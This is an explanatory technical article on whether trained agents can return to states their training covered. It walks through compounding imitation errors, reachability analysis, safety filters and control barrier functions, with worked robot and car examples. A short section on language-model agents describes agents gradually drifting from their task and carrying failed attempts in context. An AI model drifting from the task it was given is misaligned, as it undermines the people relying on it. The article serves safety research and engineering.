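# Recoverability of learned policies: returning agents to states where their training applies

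## What does it mean for a trained agent to be able to recover?

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, picks its next action from what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that engineers have fitted to recorded examples or to trial and error, which cover only part of what the agent can encounter. Recoverability concerns whether an agent in a situation its training did not cover can return to familiar conditions through its own actions, without a disaster on the way. The subject draws on control theory, where the mathematics of keeping a system inside a given set goes back to the 1940s, and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The theory developed around machines that move, but it now also matters for language models because they run commands and edit files for users.

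### A robot that someone shoves

Suppose someone shoves a walking robot in the chest. The robot's state is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its joint angles, its speed, the tilt of its trunk and the grip of the floor. The policy receives only an observation, the part of the state that the sensors pick up. The trained region is the set of states that training covered well enough for an engineer to rely on the policy there. Anything unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD). The shove is a perturbation, as is any fault, error by the agent or change in the world that takes the agent off its usual course.

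The boundary of the trained region is partly a matter of convention. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) equates the region with the support of the training data, roughly the observations that have non-zero probability under the data, and estimates that probability with a neural network. This definition is generous, because a policy can still act badly in parts of the support that the data cover thinly.

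Training can stretch the region a long way. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a single policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree H1-2, and pushed it in simulation with increasing force. Against 50 to 100 newtons the robot resisted with its ankles, up to 200 with its hips and up to 300 by taking a step. Beyond that it braced with its hands and then stood up again. The training rewarded the robot for controlling its capture point, the spot on the ground where it would have to step to stop falling:

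ξ = p + v / √(g/h)

Here p is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal velocity, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and moving at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is about 15 centimetres ahead of it. While the capture point stays within the area the feet span, the robot can keep its balance where it stands. Once the point leaves that area, in the simplified model behind the formula, the robot cannot recover without a new foothold or handhold.

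In 10,000 simulated trials from postures such as kneeling and lying on its back, the robot got upright 93.4% of the time, in five seconds on average. Training had included the same postures, along with shoves of 50 to 300 newtons, so this result mostly measures the range of states covered in training, and much less how well the robot returns from states outside that range. In a second simulator with stricter contact physics, fewer than a quarter of attempts from sitting or lying succeeded when the push exceeded 100 newtons.

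### Three kinds of perturbation

A shove puts a robot in an unusual state without changing the physics. Ice on the floor or a worn motor changes the dynamics, so the same action in the same state now has a different result. A knocked camera or a drifting gyroscope changes the observations, so the policy receives different readings of the same state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a change of dynamics as a change in p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. A change of observations is a change in p(o | s), the probability of an observation o given the state.

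The distinction matters because returning to a familiar state helps only when the unfamiliar state itself is the problem. A robot that regains its upright posture after a shove can keep walking as before. On ice, it can regain the same posture and slip again at the next step, because its policy learned to walk on a floor with more grip. A robot with a faulty gyroscope may be standing upright, then fall because its policy tries to correct a tilt that does not exist. Altered observations do not directly affect the true state, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). But they can still lead an agent into states it never met in training, as can altered dynamics.

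Researchers do not all classify changes the same way. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robust learning methods, lists external pushes under dynamics, next to friction and gravity. That is reasonable while the push lasts, but a fraction of a second later the original physics returns and only the agent's odd posture remains. The timing of a change also matters. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, 22 changes hold from the start of a run. Only the other 20, such as a camera failure or a relocated object, test recovery, because they occur mid-run.

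### Why small errors grow

An agent can also leave the trained region through its own errors. The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. When the agent acts, each action influences the next situation, so an error in one step alters the inputs to all later steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

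The argument is short. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the policy depart from the expert with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance of at least one slip is at most εT. After a slip the policy may be in states that no demonstration covered, where its training error gives no assurance at all, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 for every step that remains, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives

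J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set beside this a second bound for a policy that has learned to act well in the states it reaches itself:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

In this version, ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to reduce that error rate. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again.

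With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100 and the second, for u = 1, an extra cost of 1. Since 100 is the highest total cost possible in a hundred steps, the first bound does not rule out the policy failing at every step. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor receives its own previous output as input. The formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes at these values. The difference between 29 and 1 is smaller than the difference between the two bounds, but it is still large for a policy that is right 99% of the time.

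The factor u measures recoverability. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single wrong step sends the robot down a staircase, u is itself of order T and the bound is quadratic again, so learning to correct errors doesn't help.

Both bounds count an action as right or wrong, which suits chess moves or words in a sentence but not motor commands, where an imitator almost never matches the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can be much worse in this setting. They constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the learner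 does not know the dynamics. Two different systems can fit the same demonstrations, and the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise gives a bad case in which the error doubles with every step. Committing to several actions at a time, known as action chunking, avoids the exponential growth in the systems Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, and so do demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual course.

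Worst cases do not show how real policies behave. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) examines this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed a single action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, then tracked the gap between the disturbed run and an otherwise identical undisturbed run, usually over 24 steps. A doubling counted as clear growth and a halving as clear shrinkage. When the remaining actions in demonstrations of a lifting task were replayed without feedback, the gap clearly grew from 21% of states, clearly shrank from none, and did neither from the rest. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often removed the growth but seldom produced shrinkage, which appeared at only 3 to 88 states per task.

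The gap also grew early. Over the first eight steps, it clearly grew for 70% of lifting states, and after that it tended to level off. This is much milder than exponential growth, but the policies lacked the ability to correct the gap. Goyal concludes that training should include perturbed states and the actions that lead back from them, because ordinary imitation does not reliably teach correction.

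### Failure, safety and return

Three sets of states define recovery precisely. The failure set contains the states that the agent must never enter, such as a collision or a deleted database. The safe set contains every state from which some choice of actions avoids the failure set forever. The recoverable set contains every state from which some choice of actions leads back to the trained region without entering the failure set. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, provides methods for computing the recoverable set.

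The safe set and the recoverable set depend on whether suitable actions exist, not on whether the agent would choose them. Poddar and colleagues trained a second policy without the balance information or the gradual increase in difficulty, and it never got the robot off the ground. The robot had the same body in both cases, so a fallen posture from which the better policy could rise was recoverable even though the second policy failed to rise from it.

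A policy's familiarity with a state does not determine whether the state is safe. When someone pushes the robot arm of Reichlin and colleagues to a spot above the table that no demonstration visited, the arm may be in no danger and could stay there indefinitely, but a cloned policy may be unable to resume the task. Conversely, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall in *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on motion planning. At a braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 48 metres to stop. A driving policy that has crashed thousands of times in a simulator may be very familiar with this state, but it still cannot avoid the collision. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs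 whatever trajectory the system follows.

The doomed vehicle also exposes a weakness in the definition of the recoverable set. Its state is already in the trained region, so if the definition is taken literally, the vehicle has nothing to recover from. Returning to the trained region helps only if the agent reaches a part of it that is also safe.

LaValle's other example is a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse out. The car is in the safe set because it can stop and stay there forever without hitting anything. But if it was trained only on open roads, no sequence of actions can return it to the states its training covered. It would therefore satisfy a safety guarantee even though it cannot recover.

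Whether an agent can recover from a state depends largely on what the designer puts into the failure set. A robot that can no longer avoid falling is unrecoverable if falling counts as failure, but it may be recoverable if only damage counts. Poddar and colleagues chose the more lenient definition in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), where a humanoid regains its balance when it can, and otherwise softens the fall and gets up afterwards. A fall did not by itself end a training run, but the run ended if the torso hit the ground with high force or the robot stayed low for two seconds without gaining height.

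### Staying in a set and coming back to it

Control theory distinguishes between staying in a set of states and returning to it, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the terms for both. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, as a fence around a flat lawn keeps a ball in. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start outside it, within some surrounding region, approach it over time, as a ball nudged from the bottom of a bowl rolls back. Invariance alone doesn't guarantee that a system already outside the set will return, and real systems do end up outside, because noise and model errors push them across boundaries that they would never cross in theory.

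Ames and colleagues use "safe set" for whatever set of states a designer chooses to keep the system in. This set can be much smaller than the set of all states from which failure is avoidable, so a system can leave it and still be able to avoid failure.

Goyal insists that both properties belong to a controller and a system taken together. A human demonstrator who sees the gripper slide off course steers it back, so the human and robot together are stable. The recordings show mostly the intended course and few corrections, and a policy trained on them is not guaranteed to be stable when it controls the same robot.

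### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls, such as running a command or changing a file, and reading the results. Its policy is the model, and its state has two parts. One is the context, which is the text the model can see, including its instructions, earlier actions and tool results. The other is the outside world, such as files, databases and delivered messages. An operator can restore either part without the other. Clearing the context removes a mistaken plan but does not bring back a file that the agent deleted while following it. Restoring the file from a backup leaves the mistaken plan in the context, along with a record of edits that no longer exist, and the agent may keep acting on both. The two parts can also go wrong separately. For example, an agent can gradually depart from its task, which researchers call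 drift, while every file is still correct. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that work through a command line, run into an error, diagnose it and repair it. Such a repair fixes the outside world, but the failed attempt usually stays in the context, where it can influence every later action.

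## How does reachability analysis find the states from which return is possible?

Reachability analysis works backwards from a set of states, such as the failure set or the trained region, and computes the states from which a system must, or can, end up there. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is its most flexible form. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), it handles nonlinear dynamics, outside disturbances and sets of any shape, and the calculation that finds the set also gives the action to take in each state. But it needs a model of the dynamics, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

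### From a margin to a value

The method starts from a margin function l(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure. The margin is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. Engineers usually use the signed distance to the set's edge. For a car approaching a wall, l is the remaining distance d. The margin describes only the present moment, so a car 10 metres from the wall has the same margin whether it is parked or moving at 100 kilometres an hour.

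The safety value V(s) takes in the whole future. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as the best achievable worst-case margin:

V(s) = max over action sequences of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t) ]

For any one sequence of actions, the inner minimum is the agent's smallest margin from failure over time. The outer maximum is the largest value of this minimum that any sequence can achieve. If V(s) is positive, some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. If V(s) is negative, every sequence leads to failure, and s belongs to the backward reachable tube of the failure set. The states outside the tube form the safe set.

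Nobody can search every sequence of actions, but the problem splits into steps. The worst margin over the whole future is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the worst margin from the next step onwards. No action can change the margin now. The agent therefore only has to pick the action whose successor state has the highest value, which gives

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. This is a Bellman equation, one that expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a Bellman equation that adds up rewards over time. Here a minimum replaces the sum, so no amount of later success can make up for a single entry into the failure set.

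To solve the equation, a program sets V equal to l everywhere and then applies the right-hand side to all states again and again. Each pass looks one step further ahead. Take a car at 20 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and let each step last one second. Before the first pass, V is negative only for a car already in the wall. After one pass it is negative for a car within 17.5 metres, since the car covers that distance in a second even under full braking. The threshold rises to 30 metres after two passes, 37.5 after three and 40 after four. There it stays, because by then the car has come to rest. In closed form,

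V(d, v) = d − v² / (2b)

with v the speed and b the braking deceleration. Sixty metres from the wall, the car has a value of 20 metres. Every second of coasting uses up 20 metres of it, so the driver has one second in hand before braking becomes compulsory.

### Wet roads and worst cases

Suppose rain halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared. The car now needs 80 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, its value drops from +20 to −20, even though its position and speed have not changed. Even with immediate full braking, it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second. A controller that still used the dry-road value would not brake until 40 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 14 metres per second.

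A shove changes the agent's state but not the value function V. If the dynamics change, V and the safe set change too, so values computed beforehand may be wrong for every state.

The standard protection is to include a disturbance w in the model and to treat it as an opponent that tries to cause failure:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of [ min over w of V(s′) ] }

The order of the two inner operations matters because the opponent moves second, knowing the agent's action. Bansal and colleagues call this an instantaneous informational advantage. The opponent can respond to the actions taken so far but cannot foresee later ones. Real wind does not respond to a pilot, but a guarantee has to cover every wind that might blow, including the worst one for the action the pilot has chosen.

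For the car, the designer might allow for any braking deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. The worst case is 2.5 throughout, so at 20 metres per second the safe set begins 80 metres from the wall, whatever the weather. The guarantee now holds in the rain, but on dry days the car must start braking twice as far from the wall as it needs to. The guarantee fails again on ice, where the car decelerates at less than 2.5.

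In continuous time the Bellman equation turns into a partial differential equation, which Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write as

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V } = 0

with V = l at the final time. Here x is the state, u the control and f the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which safety improves fastest, and the best control is the one that moves the state furthest in that direction under the worst disturbance. The second term keeps V from ever exceeding the present margin.

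### Reaching the trained region while avoiding failure

V can be positive even when the agent cannot return, as with the car in the dead-end alley. The reach-avoid problem formalises return by requiring the system to reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. When the target is the trained region, the solution is the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the agent can return without failing.

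Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the Bellman equation for it. It needs a second margin, r(s), which is positive inside the trained region and negative outside. One candidate is the data density that Reichlin and colleagues estimate, minus a threshold. With signs chosen to match those above, the equation is

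W(s) = min{ l(s), max{ r(s), max over a of W(s′) } }

If s is in the failure set, l(s) is negative and so is W(s), regardless of which states follow. If s is outside the failure set and in the trained region, both margins are positive and so is W(s). In all other states, W(s) depends on the best successor. A positive W therefore means that some sequence of actions leads back to the trained region without passing through failure.

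Reachability analysis must find the states from which the agent can reach the target without failing first. Hsu and colleagues point out that we can't find this set by separately computing the states from which the agent can reach the target and those from which it can avoid failure, then taking the overlap. The overlap wrongly includes states from which the agent can do either but not both. For example, a wheeled robot on a landing can stay there safely forever, and it can reach the familiar floor below by falling down the stairs, but it has no safe way down. The overlap also leaves out states from which the agent can reach the target but can't avoid failing afterwards, which still count as successes.

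The second possibility is a danger when the target is a trained region. Suppose a driving policy was trained only at speeds up to 10 metres per second, and the car is doing 20 on a dry road, 35 metres from the wall. Slowing to 10 takes 30 metres, which leaves the car at a trained speed but 5 metres from the wall. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it crashes. Under the equation for W, this is still a successful return. Replacing r(s) with the smaller of r(s) and V(s) fixes this by shrinking the target to trained states that are also safe. This change requires solving first for V and then for W. The car would then need the full 40 metres for its return to count as successful.

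A designer could instead use ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent to return, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for failing. Hsu and colleagues compared this approach, which sums costs over time, with a reach-avoid version on a simulated point that drifts steadily upwards and can steer only sideways. With one set of obstacles, the ordinary version learned well only if the penalty was large enough. With two thin obstacles, it failed to steer round them from the region they blocked, even when training runs ended at each collision. The reach-avoid version, which has no penalty to tune, got nearly all starting positions right.

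### A filter that acts at the last moment

Once V is available, it can protect an agent whose policy has no guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for overriding actions the monitor rejects. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability supplies all three. While V is well above zero, the filter allows every action. When V reaches zero, it substitutes the action that maximises V. In the car example, the filter would leave the policy in control until the car was 40 metres from the wall, then brake.

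This interferes as little as possible, but a policy that keeps heading for the boundary causes the filter to switch on and off, which can make the motion jerky. Filters based on control barrier functions correct actions more gradually. Replacing V with W gives a filter that preserves the possibility of return as well as safety.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes such a filter on a real quadrotor that was learning to fly by trial and error. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The filter also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in the computed guarantee, which partly addresses the wet road problem. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance mid-flight, the quadrotor retreated from it safely.

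Aircraft engineers often call this arrangement run time assurance, as Hobbs and Feron (2021) do in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. One deployed example is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It repeatedly predicts the path of a set escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then hands control back, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

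The F-16 system does not need V, because predicting a single manoeuvre provides both the monitor and the fallback. It treats as safe only the states from which that manoeuvre works. Other states may allow only a different escape, such as a turn into a valley, so the protected set can be smaller than the true safe set. The protected set also takes far less computation to find.

### The cost of a grid

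The classical method computes V by dividing the state space into cells and storing a number for each. With 100 cells per dimension, three dimensions need a million cells and six need 10¹². At four bytes per cell, the six-dimensional table needs four terabytes. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that grids have been used in practice only up to six dimensions. A humanoid robot with 37 joints would need 10⁷⁴ cells for its joint angles, without counting velocities.

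Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training doesn't require known values of V. The program draws states at random, inserts the network's output into the partial differential equation and adjusts the network to reduce the error in the equation. A second term in the training objective ties V to the known margin l at the final time. Without it, a useless constant function would also satisfy the equation. Training begins at the final time and gradually extends backwards. The network uses sine activation functions because both the equation and the safe action depend on the gradient of V, which networks with the usual activation functions represent poorly.

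Bansal and Tomlin first tested the method on a chase between two vehicles, a three-dimensional problem with a nearly exact solution for comparison. After about 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the learned tube misclassified 0.43% of the volume. A nine-dimensional problem with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. The network found dangerous states that a pair-by-pair analysis misses, in which the pursuer forces the two evaders to collide with each other. A ten-dimensional reach-avoid problem, in which two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road and both reach their destinations, took 25 hours. The training time rose slowly because it depends much more on how complicated V is than on the number of dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect this to hold for every system.

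### Learning the value from experience

DeepReach requires equations for the dynamics. Reinforcement learning requires only the ability to act and observe the result, but the Bellman equation for V is poorly suited to it because the equation can have many solutions. Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from the wall and its best option is to stay put. Its next state is its present state, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}. Every number up to 5 satisfies this, including −100, so a network that begins with a bad guess may never correct it. The update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not always bring two candidate functions closer together by a fixed factor.

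Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. The update is now a contraction, so it converges to a single solution from any starting guess, and standard learning algorithms apply. For the parked car, that solution is V = 5. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions on small problems, and learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding equation with an opposing disturbance.

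Discounting makes distant dangers count for less. Suppose the margin is 10 now, stays at 10 for several steps, and then falls to −10 whatever the agent does. For a failure n steps away, the discounted value works out as

V = 10 − 20γⁿ

The true value is −10 at every n. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is positive when the failure is at least seven steps away. With γ = 0.99, it is positive when the failure is at least 69 steps away, which is 1.4 seconds at 50 steps per second. A state from which failure is unavoidable can therefore look safe, and the usual response is to raise γ towards 1 during training.

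The discounted equation for return is conservative. Hsu and colleagues proved that for any γ below 1, the states with a favourable discounted value all belong to the true reach-avoid set, and that under mild conditions the two sets converge as γ approaches 1. The equation can miss states from which return is possible because a run cut short before the agent has returned counts as a failure to return, whereas a run cut short before a crash counts as safe.

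That proof applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. Hsu and colleagues looked for states in which the network predicted success but the learned policy failed. The false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23.3% for a game between an attacking and a defending car. They therefore advise not trusting the network's predictions on their own. Before the agent takes an action, a simulator plays out the learned recovery from the resulting state, and the filter allows the action only if that recovery succeeds. The F-16 system uses the same kind of check. For the simple cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero by construction, though only as far as the simulator is accurate.

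Raising γ also makes learning less stable, because the contraction weakens as γ nears 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two parameters to control accuracy and stability separately. The method takes the worst margin over a randomly chosen number of observed steps, up to a cap, and only sometimes includes the network's own estimate of what comes later. A single update then carries information about a fall back many steps, while the older method carries it back one step at a time. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on the real robot, this method estimated the boundary of the safe set and the size of the margin more accurately than one-step learning. The learned value applies only to the robot's existing walking policy, so a bad value means that this policy will fail, but a better policy might still recover.

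If the next state is partly random and any outcome is possible, a strict worst-case analysis rejects almost every state. Ganai and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the margin with a record of whether failure occurs, so the value becomes the probability of failure. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to return, using a value that acts as a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely.

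None of these approximations keeps a guarantee for each individual state. If the model is right, a grid solution is accurate to within the resolution of the grid, so its errors are small and engineers can estimate them. A trained network has a low average error over sampled states, but its error in any particular state can still be large. Errors matter most near the boundary, where the filter has to act. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend grids for small systems with known equations, DeepReach and its successors for large systems with known equations, and reinforcement learning for systems accessible only as a black box.

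### Corrections to the theory

In the exact theory, results known as level-set theorems justify classifying a state by the sign of V. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, showed that widely cited versions of these theorems omit two conditions. First, for any given action, the set of velocities that the disturbance can produce must be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. Second, failure sets must include their boundaries and target sets must exclude theirs.

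Their first counterexample is a vehicle moving forward at constant speed towards a single-point obstacle. The controller can push sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the disturbance must push with a strength of exactly −1 or exactly 1. Even when the vehicle is directly in line with the obstacle, the controller can always avoid it. The controller starts by not pushing. Because the disturbance has to push, at some moment the vehicle is slightly off the line, and from then on the controller pushes towards that side to preserve the gap. The older theorem classes the states directly in line with the obstacle as ones where collision is unavoidable, because their computed value is zero.

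In this case the older theorem was too pessimistic. The second counterexample shows the opposite error, which matters more for recovery. The same point is now the target, and the disturbance may push with any strength from −1 to 1. The value is again zero, which a published theorem takes to imply that the controller can reach the target, but the disturbance can always prevent it. If the target were a trained region, the theorem would wrongly certify that the agent can return. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not be immediately concerned, since the errors affect only states where V is exactly zero. A filter that acts at a small positive value avoids them.

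### When the agent misjudges its own state

The analysis above assumes that the agent knows its state exactly. Real robots estimate their state from noisy sensors, and Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, show how badly a standard filter can perform when it relies on an estimate. By the time the estimated state reaches the tube's boundary, the true state may already be inside. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that is large enough now may be too small a second later.

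Paudel and Borquez address this by including the uncertainty in the state, which then contains the estimate and its covariance, the matrix that describes the likely size and direction of the error. They expand the failure set by a chosen number of standard deviations and let the opponent control the surprises in future measurements, within limits. A planar quadrotor's state grows from six dimensions to nine, too many for a grid, so they trained the value with DeepReach. They compared filters in three simulated tasks with deliberately high sensor noise. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with margins of three standard deviations.

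| Filter | Quadrotor passing an obstacle | Car passing an obstacle | Evader chased by a pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.4% | 25.4–31.4% |
| Standard reachability | 70.8% | 61.3% | 24.3–30.4% |
| Standard, with the largest fixed margin | 0% | 0% | 4.1–7.2% |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 0% | 0.1–2.5% |

In the chase, the standard filter was barely better than none. A filter with a large fixed margin worked as well as the estimation-aware filter in the two obstacle tasks, but it interfered more. For the car, it was active 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. The estimation-aware filter was still cautious in the chase, where it intervened in at least 91% of runs and its unsafe region averaged 14 to 37 times the area of the standard filter's. The learned value also had errors. On a slice of the chase problem small enough to compute on a grid, the network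 marked 4% to 8.5% of the unsafe states as safe.

If the value is correct and the estimator's stated uncertainty is accurate, the pursued vehicle is guaranteed at least a 98.9% chance of being outside the failure set at any given instant. The theory gives no such figure for a whole run. If the errors at 100 separate instants were independent, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure at all of them would be only about one in three. Collision rates measured in simulation are far lower than that would suggest, but they are not a guarantee, and Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for entire trajectories to future work.

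## How do control barrier functions bring a system back to its safe set?

A control barrier function (CBF) tests how a system is changing at the present moment, so a controller can apply it without searching through possible futures. It rests on a theorem that the mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let C be the set in which the designer wants to keep the system, and let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside C, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Provided that the gradient of h is nowhere zero on the boundary, C is forward invariant if and only if

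h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

where h′ is the rate of change of h over time. To leave C, the system would have to cross the boundary with h falling, which the condition rules out. But the condition applies only on the boundary, so it demands nothing of a system that is already outside.

Early extensions required some action to keep h from falling anywhere in C. Ames and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary. If h is a car's distance from a wall, for example, the car could never move closer to the wall at all. The modern definition instead limits how fast h may fall. The function h is a CBF on a domain D, which contains C and usually some states around it, if every state x in D satisfies

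max over u of h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the action, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. Inside C, h may fall, but the fastest it may fall shrinks to zero as the system nears the boundary. On the boundary, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Outside C, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h must rise.

For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's own speed and τ is the minimum gap in seconds. Suppose τ is 2 seconds and both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second, so the required gap is 50 metres. If another driver cuts in 30 metres ahead at the same speed, h drops to −20, although the cars have not collided. With α(h) = h/10, h must rise by at least 2 metres per second. The car must therefore brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, which lets it drop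 back without an emergency stop.

### The guarantee and the filter

The main theorem in Ames and colleagues states that if h is a CBF on D, any controller that satisfies the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state makes C forward invariant and asymptotically stable in D. Stability means that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of C but not out of D, the same controller drives it back. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) states the stability result only for compact (closed and bounded) sets.

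A CBF can correct any existing policy. At each instant, the filter takes the policy's proposed action u₀ and solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

For systems of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, which include most robots and vehicles, the constraint is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in milliseconds. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit formula for the solution when there is a single constraint and no limits on u. If the proposed action meets the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest sufficient correction in the direction that raises h most efficiently.

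### A system that starts outside

Take a cart whose motor sets its velocity directly, so that x′ = u. The safe set is x ≤ 0, h = −x and α(h) = h. Since h′ = −u, the condition becomes u ≤ −x. The cart starts at x = 2 and its policy proposes standing still. The filter substitutes u = −x, and the distance outside shrinks as

x(t) = 2e^(−t)

After three seconds the cart is 0.1 from the boundary. It keeps getting closer but never reaches it, because the required speed falls with the distance.

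If the motor is limited to a speed of 0.5, the quadratic program has no solution at x = 2, where the condition requires a speed of 2. The condition can be met only where x ≤ 0.5, so D shrinks to that region. The cart can still return from x = 2, because at full speed it reaches the boundary in four seconds. The guarantee fails there because of the choice of α. With α(h) = h/4, the condition at x = 2 requires a speed of exactly 0.5, and the guarantee covers the starting point again.

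No choice of α helps if the cart also drifts outwards at 0.6. At full effort it still moves away at 0.1, so it would leave the safe set even if it started inside. The theorem therefore guarantees return only from within D, which depends on actuator strength and model accuracy. The shape of h can also prevent return. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which h levels off at −1 away from the safe set. Its gradient there is zero, so no action can raise it.

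### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose the motor is strong enough, but the designer's model omits the drift of 0.6. The filter still sets u = −x, so the cart's true velocity is 0.6 − x. From x = 2, the cart moves inwards and stops at x = 0.6, which is outside the safe set but within a slightly larger one.

Input-to-state safety makes this weaker property precise by requiring an enlarged set to be forward invariant, with the enlargement depending on the size of the disturbance. An ordinary CBF does not always provide input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system x′ = −x + x²u with safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the state decays towards zero, even from outside the set. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through the input, the equation becomes x′ = x² − x, and a state starting on the boundary grows without limit in 0.7 seconds.

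The repair adds to the controller a term equal to the input's influence on h, which here is −x². The corrected system is guaranteed to stay in the set x ≤ 2 + d²/4 for disturbances up to size d, which here, with d = 1, means x ≤ 2.25. The general method works because the correction is strongest where the disturbance affects h most.

This still allows even a small disturbance to push the system slightly outside the original set. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, close that gap by requiring

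h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + γ₁y + γ₂y²

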